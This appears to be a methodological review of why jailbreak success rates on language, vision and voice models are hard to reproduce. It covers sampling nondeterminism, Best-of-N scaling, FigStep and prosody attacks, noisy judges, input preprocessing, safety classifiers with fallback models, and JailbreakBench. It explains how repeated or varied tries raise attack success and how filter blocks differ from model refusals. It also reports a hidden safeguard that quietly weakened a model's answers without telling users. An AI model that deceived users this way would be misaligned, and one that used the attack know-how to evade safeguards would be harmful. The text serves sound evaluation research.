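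Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team switched to routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence that changes in batch size had caused the differences. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to process a batch of requests instead of 26, so providers have a reason not to adopt them.

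Two teams could therefore send the same attack to the same weights at temperature zero, one at a busy hour and one at a quiet hour, and get different replies. It is less clear how often this would turn a refusal into an answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that the effect can be large enough to invalidate a benchmark that ignores it. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found that replies to thousands of requests sent to OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds diverged at only a small number of token positions.

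The most direct evidence on jailbreaks also points to a small effect. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each forbidden request 500 times as unaltered text at temperature zero. The share of requests that worked at least once barely rose with more tries, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rounding can also shift the probabilities at higher temperatures, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out, but the shift would usually be hard to notice amid the randomness of sampling.

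### One try and ten tries

If each try of an attack on a request works with probability p, and the tries are independent, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Applying this formula to a whole set of requests also requires assuming that p is the same for every request. The table shows how much this assumption matters. In both columns, the attack works on 4% of requests when the tester tries each one once.

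| Tries per request | Every request works 4% of the time | One request in ten works 40% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 10.0% |

A paper that reports a 4% success rate from single tries and a paper that reports 33.5% for at least one success in ten tries may have tested the same attack on the same model. A reader can't convert one figure into the other without the results of individual tries, because the conversion depends on how the chance of success varies between requests.

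Repeated tries may not be independent. At temperature zero, repeating an input adds almost no information. Later tries are more likely to succeed when an attack rewrites its prompt after each refusal, and less likely to succeed when a provider restricts an account after several forbidden requests.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula against the Best-of-N data, which cover 159 forbidden requests. For each request on its own, the results followed the formula. The average over all requests did not. It rose more slowly, roughly as

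−log(ASR) ≈ a × n^(−b),

where a and b are constants that differ between models. The reason is that a few requests have an extremely low p. Once the easy requests have all succeeded, further tries help only with the hard ones. Llama 3 8B was the exception, because every request worked on it within the allowed number of tries and no hard ones remained. Hughes and colleagues also found that much the same requests were hard on different models, with rank correlations usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so equal p is a poor assumption for closed models too.

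The power law allows rough forecasts. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 tries on text models and predicted the success rate at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models easiest to break. According to *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), which includes tests on four closed models, a strong enough attack follows an exponential curve instead of a power law. A tester therefore can't assume the same curve for every attack.

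"Number of tries" can also mean either how many variations of an input a tester makes or how many times the tester sends each one. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) gives these separate symbols, N for variations and M for replies per variation. When Hughes and colleagues sent spoken requests to GPT-4o 500 times, random variations of the recordings succeeded about three times as often as repeats of the original.

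### FigStep with more tries and higher temperatures

Gong and colleagues tested how repetition affects an image attack by sending FigStep images for 50 questions to three open-weight models (a larger LLaVA model, a version of MiniGPT4 built on Llama 2, and CogVLM). They counted a question as a success if any try worked. The last column shows what the formula predicts for five tries if every question has the same p.

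| Model | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | Predicted for 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 82% | 92% | 94% | almost 100% |
| MiniGPT4 | about 60% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| CogVLM | about 60% | 82% | not stated | 99% |

With three tries, the success rate was above 80% on all three models. MiniGPT4's success rate rose by nearly 40 points between one try and ten, although its weights never changed. If two papers on a closed model reported a drop of that size, it would look as if the model had been patched. The success rates were also lower than predicted, as expected if some questions are much harder than others.

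The same team varied the temperature, apparently with five tries per question as in its other tests.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| MiniGPT4 | 58% | 88% | 90% |
| CogVLM | 44% | 56% | 72% |

At temperature zero, LLaVA and MiniGPT4 scored about the same with five tries as they had with one try at their usual settings. This makes sense, since five nearly identical replies are worth little more than one. A higher temperature therefore helps partly by making repeated tries useful.

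CogVLM's results are harder to explain. Gong and colleagues list default settings for it that keep only the most likely token at each step. With these settings, repeating a query or changing the temperature should make almost no difference. Both made a large difference, so the model was probably not running with these settings throughout.

### Up to 7,200 tries on GPT-4o's voice interface

Best-of-N sends randomly altered versions of a forbidden request until one works or the tester reaches a limit, N. Hughes and colleagues used it on text, image and audio models. For the audio test, people read 159 forbidden requests aloud, and the team sent variations of each recording at a temperature of 1. With up to 7,200 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 71% of the requests on GPT-4o's Realtime API (the paper's introduction gives 72%). Image attacks on GPT-4o with the same limit succeeded on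 56% of requests.

A GPT-4o judge flagged possible successes, and the researchers then reviewed every flagged response by hand. The manual review matters with so many tries, because even a judge that rarely makes mistakes would wrongly flag some of the thousands of harmless replies. The researchers counted a response as a success if it gave relevant information, even if the information was incomplete.

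The 71% figure is compatible with the near-total refusals in the AHELM benchmark because the AHELM team tried each prompt only once. If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each try, a 71% success rate after 7,200 tries would require a p of only about 0.017%, or one success in 5,800 tries. A test with one try for each of a few hundred prompts would probably find no successes at all. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true average p is higher, but the two results are still compatible.

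Best-of-N also shows that re-testing a fixed input can be very misleading. Hughes and colleagues took inputs that had worked once and sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1. On average, the text inputs worked again 30% of the time, the images 25% and the recordings 15%. The Best-of-N search stops at its first success, so it tends to collect inputs that worked by luck.

Suppose a second team took all of the roughly 113 successful recordings from the GPT-4o test and sent each one once to the same unchanged model. If 15% worked, the team would have 17 successes for the 159 requests and would report a success rate of 11%, not 71%. (The 15% is an average for audio attacks, and the figure for GPT-4o may be different.) OpenAI would appear to have fixed the problem, even though the files, the model and the judge were the same.

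Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this. Inputs then tended to work either nearly every time or almost never, but the average improved only from about 29% to 33% across the six text models in the paper's table. (The caption gives averages of 32% and 47%, which don't match the table's values.) Running the whole attack at temperature zero lowered its success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so a later team that changed only this setting might or might not notice a difference, depending on the model.

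### How many questions a re-test needs

Even with the same number of tries, a small test gives an imprecise result. In Gong and colleagues' test of GPT-4V, FigStep worked on 17 of 50 questions, or 34%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where r is the observed rate, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 17 successes in 50, it runs from 22% to 48%. The original VoiceJailbreak test was smaller still, and its result of 22 successes in 30 has an interval of 56% to 86%.

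A tester who wants to detect a change needs enough questions to tell two such results apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate r₁ to rate r₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each test needs about

n = 7.84 × (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / (r₁ − r₂)².

| Fall in success rate | Questions needed in each test |
|---|---|
| 15% to 5% | about 140 |
| 34% to 24% | about 320 |
| 50% to 40% | about 385 |
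| 34% to 14% | about 70 |

With 50 questions in each test, a real fall from 34% to 24% would produce a significant result only about one time in five, so a team that found no significant difference would have learned very little about whether the rate had fallen.

The formula assumes that each team draws its own questions. If the second team reuses the first team's questions, repeated tries can replace extra questions, because a hard question is hard in both tests. Sending the same 50 questions seven times each on both dates would be enough to detect a 10-point fall in the average per-attempt success rate. The result would apply only to those 50 questions, but a re-test usually aims to measure only the original questions.

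### Judges that give different verdicts

A language model used as a judge also samples its output, so at a temperature above zero it can classify the same response as harmful on one run and safe on the next. Monteuuis and colleagues studied how much this affects published success rates. They ran four text attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and the multi-turn Crescendo) on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and used two versions of Llama Guard as judges.

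They define a stricter success rate that counts an attack on a request only if the judge returns a harmful verdict k times in a row. Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge that they tested. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at zero, the rate was the same for one verdict and for ten. Raising that temperature to 1 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points. Crescendo's rate under the ten-verdict rule fell the most, from 86% to 32%.

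The paper's introduction describes the 54 points as inflation of the single-verdict rate, but the experiment shows a fall in the ten-verdict rate. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row causes some of that fall by itself. If a judge calls a response harmful 91% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only about 39% of the time, which is enough to lower a rate of 86% to about 33%. Under this rule, a judge that is right nine times out of ten would reject most real successes.

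For the same reason, the 12 to 24 points don't establish Monteuuis and colleagues' claim that single verdicts overstate success. A noisy judge can err in either direction, and over many responses the result of using single verdicts will be close to the judge's average opinion. Taking the majority of ten verdicts would reduce the noise without making success harder to achieve. The experiment does show that results from papers using different rules can't be compared.

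The study is also weaker evidence about the attacks than its summary suggests. The summary reports that success rates fall by up to 30 points when a jailbreak prompt has to succeed more than once. But when the judge's temperature was zero, the rates stayed exactly the same however many successes were required, even though the target model's temperature was normally 0.5. That would be very unlikely if the target had written a new reply each time, so the judge almost certainly scored the same saved reply ten times. The resampling test in the Best-of-N paper is better evidence of whether a jailbreak works repeatedly.

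The attack's stopping rule had a similar effect. Best-of-N normally stops at the first reply that the judge flags. When Monteuuis and colleagues made the attacks continue until a candidate had passed ten checks, the ten-verdict success rate rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Two papers could therefore report "Best-of-N" results that differ by up to 30 points because of a stopping rule that neither mentions.

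The sample is small for such precise claims. The appendix describes 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each, or 5,000 results per condition, but the main text refers to a set of 10 prompts, in which one changed verdict moves a seed's result by 10 points. Nearly all the published percentages are even numbers, as they would be with 50 results from 10 prompts and five seeds. The 95% confidence interval around an 80% success rate would extend about one point either side with 5,000 results, but it runs from 67% to 89% with 50. It should be even wider, because five runs on the same prompt aren't independent.

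The study covers only text, open-weight models and classifier-style judges. Monteuuis and colleagues left out closed models because they believed systematic jailbreak tests would break the providers' terms of service. They name image and audio attacks as future work, so the size of these effects for FigStep or VoiceJailbreak is unknown.

### Whether to report the target's temperature

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that papers don't need to report the target model's temperature during evaluation. They found that temperature changed success rates by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and never changed which attack did best.

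That conclusion is reasonable for ranking attacks within one study, but not for a reproduction, which compares absolute rates from two studies. An 18-point gap is larger than some of the 12-to-24-point effects that the same paper says must be reported, and it would be easy to mistake for the effect of a model update. Earlier in the paper, the researchers themselves blame unreported temperatures for making results incomparable. With about 50 results per condition, some of the gap may be due to chance, but in that case the test was too small to show that temperature is unimportant.

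Temperature also affects image jailbreaks. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, raising it from 0 to 1 increased FigStep's success rate by 10 percentage points on LLaVA, 28 on CogVLM and 32 on MiniGPT4. Reporting the temperature takes one line, and later teams can't match it otherwise. If a closed model doesn't allow a custom temperature, testers can still run each input many times and publish every result.

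## Processing and safety filters around the model

Like random sampling, the software around the model can change a jailbreak result even if the weights stay the same. This software converts pictures and recordings before they reach the model, and its safety filters can block a request or pass it to another model. Providers publish exact rules for some of these steps but much less about others.

### How pictures change before the model reads them

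Testers can calculate how much a large picture will shrink. The table applies OpenAI's published rules, and those in Anthropic's *Vision* and *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, to a 3000 × 3000 pixel picture sent through the API with default settings. The last column shows what happens to a letter 40 pixels tall.

| Model | Size the model receives | Height of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 768 × 768 | 10 pixels |
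| Claude models before 4.7 | 1092 × 1092 | 15 pixels |
| GPT-5.4 | 1600 × 1600 | 21 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1932 × 1932 | 26 pixels |
| GPT-5.2 | 2048 × 2048 | 27 pixels |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 3000 × 3000 | 40 pixels |

These differences matter most for attacks like FigStep, which put words in a picture. If a team re-tests old attack images on a newer model, the words may be much clearer in the newer model's input than they were in the original target's. That could make the attack more likely to work, because the model can read the request, or less likely, because a filter can read it too. A 700 × 700 pixel picture avoids the problem, since no model in the table resizes it.

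Image size limits also change. An older version of Anthropic's guide limited the long edge to 1,568 pixels for all models, but the current version has a higher limit for newer models. If a paper says only that it followed the provider's guide and gives no date, it is unclear how its images were processed.

Outsiders sometimes notice a change before OpenAI's guide mentions it. In *GPT-5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that OpenAI billed the same picture as 350 tokens on GPT-5.1 and 273 on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also described a black-and-white checkerboard as completely black, while GPT-5.1 described it correctly. The user concluded that OpenAI had switched from large tiles to the smaller patches that its newer models use, and complained that OpenAI had not updated the guide. The current guide lists GPT-5.2 among the patch-based models, which confirms the user's conclusion.

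Token counts are a useful check, but they show only how many pieces the service cut the picture into, and they can mislead. OpenAI charged 327 tokens for the same picture on GPT-5.2 through its newer interface, which the user attributed to a price multiplier rather than different processing. In *OpenAI must document the input image pricing of gpt-image-2 (so I did)*, another forum user inferred three unpublished steps from the charges for an image-editing model, including one that enlarges small pictures. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from a bill whether the model received an enlarged picture.

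Providers describe other steps only vaguely. Anthropic mentions that it converts file formats and corrects image orientation, but its guide to coordinates doesn't explain how. It also converts PDF pages to images at sizes the user can't control. Google's *Media resolution* describes a setting that lets developers choose a detail level for each image sent to Gemini 3 or 4, and recommends a level that uses up to 1,120 tokens for most images. Recording that level lets a tester reproduce the token budget, but not necessarily the exact pixels.

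On Anthropic's API, a tester can set an option that rejects an oversized picture instead of shrinking it, but padding, format conversion and orientation correction still happen. The API accepts images of up to 10 MB and Amazon Bedrock only 5 MB, so a tester would have to compress a 7 MB attack image for Bedrock. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text in a picture hard to read.

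### How speech changes before the model hears it

Speech can lose information at several points. Resampling a recording to 16,000 measurements per second removes any sound above 8,000 hertz. Turn detection can cut a recording off at a pause. In a cascaded voice system, transcription then keeps only the words.

Tone of voice can strongly affect whether a jailbreak works on a model that takes in sound directly. Qian and Li (2026), in *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, kept the words of 95 forbidden requests the same and varied how a synthetic voice spoke them. On the open-weight Qwen2-Audio, a neutral voice succeeded on 4 requests and the most effective delivery on 38. The effect should mostly disappear in a cascade, where the model receives only a transcript of the speech.

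Testers can use harmless audio to check whether tone of voice reaches the model. They could play one ordinary sentence in a calm voice and in an angry one, and ask the assistant each time which it heard. An assistant that was only guessing would be right half the time, so the check needs several repeats.

Qian and Li converted every recording to a single channel at 16,000 samples per second and set them all to the same loudness. Another team can copy these steps, but the service may convert the submitted files again before passing them to the model.

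Qian and Li also ran a small replay test. They played some of the recordings on a smartphone from one meter away in a quiet room and recorded the playback. The new recordings still led to harmful answers, but less often than the original files. They give no success rate because they don't have complete, audited counts of the trials, and they call the test a "descriptive pilot".

Their caution is justified. If 9 of 20 recordings had worked when sent directly and 5 of 20 after replay, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about a third of the time. A drop after replay is plausible, because a loudspeaker and a room distort the pitch and loudness that these attacks depend on. The result doesn't show how much of the loss came from the phone, the room or the microphone. Qian and Li have not released the dataset or code because of the risk of misuse, so other teams can't fill in the missing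 counts.

An attack that depends on words rather than tone should lose less. In 2024, Ying and colleagues converted text attacks on GPT-4o into speech. They sent the text through the API and played the speech to the mobile app by hand, with 40 requests per attack. Two attacks that reword requests in ordinary language succeeded 71 times out of 80 as text and 66 times out of 80 as speech, a difference that chance could easily produce. Two others, GCG and AutoDAN, rely partly on strings of symbols that can't be spoken. Both failed every time in the app, which the researchers attributed to the lost symbols, but the two had succeeded only 3 times out of 80 as text.

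### Classifiers and fallback models

The most detailed recent description of safety classifiers is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. Anthropic screens requests for harmful cybersecurity work in two stages:

1. A probe examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the conversation. It screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
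2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, reviews the flagged conversations. It decides whether to block them, taking the probe's verdict into account.

Unlike GPT-4V's text-reading filter, a probe works on the model's internal state, so in principle it could recognize a request whether it is typed or shown in a picture. Old image attacks may therefore fail because of the probe, even if the model itself is no better at refusing.

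When a classifier fires, the user may get a refusal or an answer from another model. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reported that, at its launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 automatically handed certain cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model-copying requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On the API, developers have to turn this fallback on. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says they can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one for each type of refusal. Anthropic doesn't publish its choices for each model.

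Fallback can corrupt a jailbreak test. If Opus 4.8 gives a harmful answer, a careless tester will count it as a jailbreak of Fable. If Opus 4.8 gives a harmless answer, the tester may conclude that Fable resisted the attack. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal instead, so the result can depend on how busy the service is.

Fallback makes the results of repeated tries even easier to misread. After a fallback, Anthropic's system stores which model answered for about an hour and sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. It identifies the conversation by a code calculated from its earlier content, so if a tester resends the same attack ten times with fallback on, the later tries could all go to Opus 4.8. Testers can avoid this by turning fallback off, or detect it by logging the model name in every response.

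A classifier can also interrupt an answer partway. If the tester streams the answer, the partial text stays visible. If the tester waits for the complete response with fallback on, Anthropic omits the partial text and the fallback model starts the answer over. The same interrupted answer could therefore get a different score depending on the setting.

### One model, two names

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these for vetted users, so a jailbreak result on one does not establish the same result on the other.

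Safeguards make a large difference to cybersecurity results. In Anthropic's tests with the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no cybersecurity results for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers fired consistently across these tests and Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks, so someone who knew only Fable 5.1, the public version, could easily underestimate the model.

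The pair also offers a rare way to separate a filter's effects from the model's. A tester can send the same attack to both versions many times, with the same system prompt and with fallback off. If Mythos 5.1 answers and Fable 5.1 doesn't, the safeguards caused the difference. If both refuse in their own words, the refusals probably come from the model's training, because Mythos 5.1 still refuses many harmful requests. Few academics can run this experiment, since Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to approved customers.

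The name Mythos 5.1 isn't enough to identify the filters. One passage of the system card describes the model as having no safeguards, while others say that Anthropic relaxes certain safeguards through separate programs for life sciences and, soon, cybersecurity. Two approved customers might therefore use the same model name with different filters. The documentation for the previous pair was simpler. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 had the safety classifiers and Mythos 5 did not.

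### Different routes to the same weights

A tester can reach the weights behind Fable 5.1 in several ways, and each could give a different success rate.

| Access route | What surrounds the model |
|---|---|
| claude.ai, the app | Anthropic's system prompt and classifiers, normally with fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Anthropic's API, fallback off | The tester's system prompt; a classifier block returns a labeled refusal |
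| Anthropic's API, fallback on | The tester's system prompt; another Claude model may answer |
| Amazon Bedrock | Blocking classifiers; the tester's own code must handle any retry on another model |
| Mythos 5.1, for approved customers | Relaxed filters |

In Anthropic's tests, the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API. A jailbreak found through the API may therefore not work in the app.

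AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns customers of Bedrock, a third-party host, that the model's refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models, and advises them to have their software handle refusals as normal responses. A team that re-tests an old attack on this model through Bedrock should therefore expect more blocks, whether or not the model itself has become harder to jailbreak.

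Outside evaluators may not test the public system. Anthropic gives them versions of the model with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. This is a reasonable way to measure what the model could do if its protections failed. But the resulting success rates come from a system the public can't use, so they may not be reproducible through the public API.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies says that safeguards vary with the type of request, the provider and how users access the model. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies calls attack time a rough measure, but with a thirty-fold difference, two teams could disagree about the same model because one tested more biological misuse requests.

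His example for access is an open-weight model, whose users can remove the guardrails altogether. He doesn't compare an app with an API or one host with another. The Claude documents are better evidence on those differences, though they mostly describe them without measuring how much each affects jailbreaks.

### Telling a filter's refusal from the model's

Anthropic's API marks the refusals that come from its classifiers, so researchers can distinguish them from the model's own. The table shows what the main signs in a response mean.

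| Sign in the response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stop reason "refusal", no text | A classifier blocked the request before any answer appeared |
| Stop reason "refusal" after some text | A classifier stopped the answer partway |
| Normal stop reason, written refusal, requested model named | The model refused |
| Normal stop reason, another model named | The fallback model answered, after a block on this turn or an earlier one |

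The response usually also names the policy area that triggered the classifier, such as cybersecurity or biology. An empty field is also normal and doesn't mean that no filter was involved. An accompanying explanation describes the decision, but Anthropic warns developers not to rely on its wording.

Papers that publish a success rate should report requests blocked by a filter separately from requests the model refused. Suppose an attack worked on 40 of 100 requests last year and works on 10 now. If classifiers blocked 60 requests and the model refused the other 30, the model's own resistance is mostly unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 60 it would have answered. If the model refused all 90 and nothing was blocked, it is much less likely that a filter caused the drop.

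A judge can also score a blocked request as a jailbreak. If a request is refused before any output, the reply is empty and has no phrase such as "I cannot", so the refusal-phrase judge that Chen and colleagues used on FigStep would count it as a jailbreak. Test software can prevent this by recording why a response ended. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, labels a classifier refusal "content_filter" when all the fallback models have also declined.

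In an app, or on an API that doesn't mark blocked requests, testers have to infer from behavior whether the model or a filter blocked a request. Ying and colleagues found that six popular jailbreak templates never worked on GPT-4V or GPT-4o, although some plain questions did. They suspected that OpenAI was detecting known patterns. This is reasonable, but training the models to refuse those templates would have produced the same result.

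Repeating a refused request gives only weak evidence of whether a filter or the model refused it. A model usually words its refusals differently each time, so an identical short message on every try suggests a filter. But a provider could make its filter vary its wording, and a well-trained model could repeat a stock phrase. If the system also blocks harmless text sent in the format of the attack, it is reacting to the format, but this doesn't show whether a filter or the model is responsible.

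### Arguments over disclosing filters

Providers hide some safeguards from users, and researchers object to this. For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model was supposed to detect requests related to developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic described the policy in the system card, but users would not know when it applied. After widespread criticism, Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days.

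In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "visible safeguards can be probed", so it has to make them robust, which takes time. The company said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch it sooner, with few false positives. According to Fortune (2026), it also argued that the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. Anthropic later apologized and called its decision "the wrong tradeoff", but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

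The probing argument has some force, because an attacker who learns that a classifier blocked a request can change it and try again, while one who receives a vague answer may not know what went wrong. Anthropic also charges for blocked biology requests, even when the model has written nothing, and says it does so to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. A research team that repeats a biology attack hundreds of times is charged in the same way.

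But hiding a safeguard also harms honest tests. If a provider secretly weakens an answer, a tester may attribute the poor result to the model or count the deliberately useless answer as a successful jailbreak. Fable 5's safeguard concerned AI development rather than the usual jailbreak topics, but the technique would work on any topic. Willison welcomed the change and argued that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Fortune links the criticism to developers' earlier complaints that Anthropic had quietly made changes that worsened its programming tool, Claude Code.

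To reproduce a test, researchers need to know whether a filter fired, which model answered, and whether the filter has changed since the original paper, but not the filter's rules or thresholds. Anthropic now discloses the first two on its API. The sample responses in its guide include the model's name but no version number for the classifier, so two teams could receive the same label from different versions of the filter. Adding a version number would tell attackers when the filter had changed, but they can already find that out by resending a request that used to work.

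## Attack inputs and details that papers leave out

Like providers, jailbreak papers often leave out details that a later tester needs, such as the attack files, the test date, the exact model version, the number of tries or the judge's settings. Two position papers describe many of these gaps, mostly in work on text attacks. Publishing the attack inputs lets others check the result, but it also lets the provider use them to stop the attack.

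### What reviews of the literature find missing

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed jailbreak papers and found that definitions of the success rate are often ambiguous and that the released code often omits the calculation. Readers usually can't correct a faulty comparison unless the original team kept very detailed logs. The reviewers had to run new experiments for one of their case studies because the logged data was not enough for a reanalysis.

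One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to a request, on the same Llama 2 model. But the paper's own attack got 392 responses per question and counted the best one, while GCG got one response. The paper calls both figures attack success rates, so a reader can learn about this difference only from the description of the set-up.

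Publishing the questions lets other researchers review and rerun them, as Chouldechova and colleagues did after Chu and colleagues released all 160 of theirs. Chouldechova's team judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions about political activities, and clearly would not for two. They also sent each question to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions, close to the 88% that Chu and colleagues reported for their most effective attack on that model. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the teams used different judges.

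Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, add that many papers test only 40 to 159 questions from a larger set and explain poorly, or not at all, how they chose them. Some papers don't describe their judge. Leaving out these details saves the first team some work but makes more for later teams, who have to rerun the older attacks on their own questions to get a fair comparison. GCG, one of these attacks, needs 256,000 passes through the model for each question at its default settings.

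Small choices in the code can matter as much as the choice of questions. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, in several reasonable set-ups. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. Such details are easily lost, even in their own paper, where the 85% run used GCG's default rule for excluding special tokens according to the text but a stricter rule according to the table.

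Neither review counts how many papers omit each detail, so the evidence shows only that papers often leave them out. The reviews' recommendations also don't mention test dates or model versions, probably because most of their examples use open-weight models. For a closed model, test dates and versions are the hardest details for a later team to recover, as with Chen and colleagues' undated tests of GPT-4V.

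Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Small question sets let academic groups test ideas quickly, and 50 questions can be enough when an attack has a very large effect. Because language is ambiguous, researchers may never find a perfect judge, and the current ones are the only practical option at scale. Image generation advanced rapidly even though researchers criticized its standard metrics, which suggests that a field can progress despite noisy measurements.

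These are good arguments for running small, imperfect tests, but not for describing them badly. Publishing the questions and the judge's instructions takes almost no effort. The progress argument is also weaker for closed models, because someone can rerun a test on an open-weight model years later and correct a wrong result, but not on a closed model that has been retired.

### Why a description isn't enough for pictures and sound

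Without the original file, a later team has to make a new one from the paper's description. For FigStep, the copy can be close if the paper gives the font, size, layout and file format.

Other attacks use a program that makes many tiny changes to an ordinary photo, using a model to decide which changes help. The result depends on the starting photo, the random choices, the model and the rounding in the graphics hardware. Two runs of the same code usually produce different pictures, and one may work better than the other. The same is true of optimized recordings.

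Even the original image file can change if it is compressed as a JPEG on its way to the second team. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block with 64 numbers per color channel, and rounds each number to a multiple of a fixed step. In a smooth part of a photo, most of these numbers are close to zero. If an attack raises one of them from 0 to 4 and the step is 10, compression returns it to 0, which removes part of the attack without visibly changing the picture.

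Compressed audio formats also discard detail that listeners are unlikely to notice, which could weaken an attack that relies on faint signals.

Nobody appears to have counted how many image and voice jailbreak papers release their files. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026), a released collection of image attacks, comes closest. It cites 14 benchmarks as examples of projects that typically don't release large sets of ready-made attacks, and five as examples of projects that do. Three benchmarks, including FigStep, are in both groups, so the lists can't be used as a count.

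### JailbreakBench's archive of attack prompts

Chao and colleagues built the JailbreakBench benchmark partly because many papers withheld their prompts and some websites that collected jailbreaks had gone offline. For each attack, their public archive stores the settings, the forbidden request, the prompt, the model's response, the judge's verdict and the number of queries. When a team submits results to the leaderboard, the software adds the evaluation date and whether the model ran locally or through a hosting company.

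The archive started with four text attacks on 100 forbidden requests. The table gives the success rates, with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

| Attack | Vicuna (open-weight) | Llama 2 (open-weight) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a helper model rewrites the prompt) | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Popular handwritten template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

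Chao and colleagues also found that the success rate changed by at most 1 to 3 percentage points when some models, particularly Vicuna and the Llama Guard judge, were run through the hosting company Together AI instead of locally. They accept both kinds of run but prefer local ones.

A much larger change came after the archive's release. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, "likely due to safety patches", and give the date June 5, 2024, which is evidently when they ran the later test. GCG had succeeded only 4% of the time on GPT-4, so the drop must have been on GPT-3.5, where the rate had been 47%.

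The fall of about 42 points is some of the best evidence that a provider changed a closed system without announcing it. The requests and attack prompts were the same, and presumably so was the judge. The fall is far larger than the differences between local and hosted runs, and too large to be chance with 100 requests. The benchmark used a version of GPT-3.5 dated November 2023, so the fall apparently happened under a name that was meant to refer to a fixed model.

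GCG's strings look like gibberish, so a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, can catch them. When Chao and colleagues put one in front of the GPT models, GCG's success rate fell to 0% on both. OpenAI could have added a similar filter for all users without changing the model's weights.

Attacks other than GCG may also have weakened on GPT-3.5. PAIR's prompts are in ordinary English, so a perplexity filter should barely affect them. With the filter, PAIR's success rate stayed at 69% on Vicuna and fell only from 34% to 30% on GPT-4, but on GPT-3.5 it fell from 71% to 17%. A stricter GPT-3.5 service would explain this. But each model had its own set of PAIR prompts, and those for GPT-3.5 may have been odd enough for the filter to block, or may have worked by luck the first time.

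A low success rate alone is poor evidence of a patch. Chao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had probably patched the handwritten template because it was popular, but the template also never worked on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published and nobody had patched. The 0% on the GPT models could therefore reflect general safety training rather than a response to this template. The GCG result is stronger evidence of a patch because the same prompts had a higher success rate in an earlier test.

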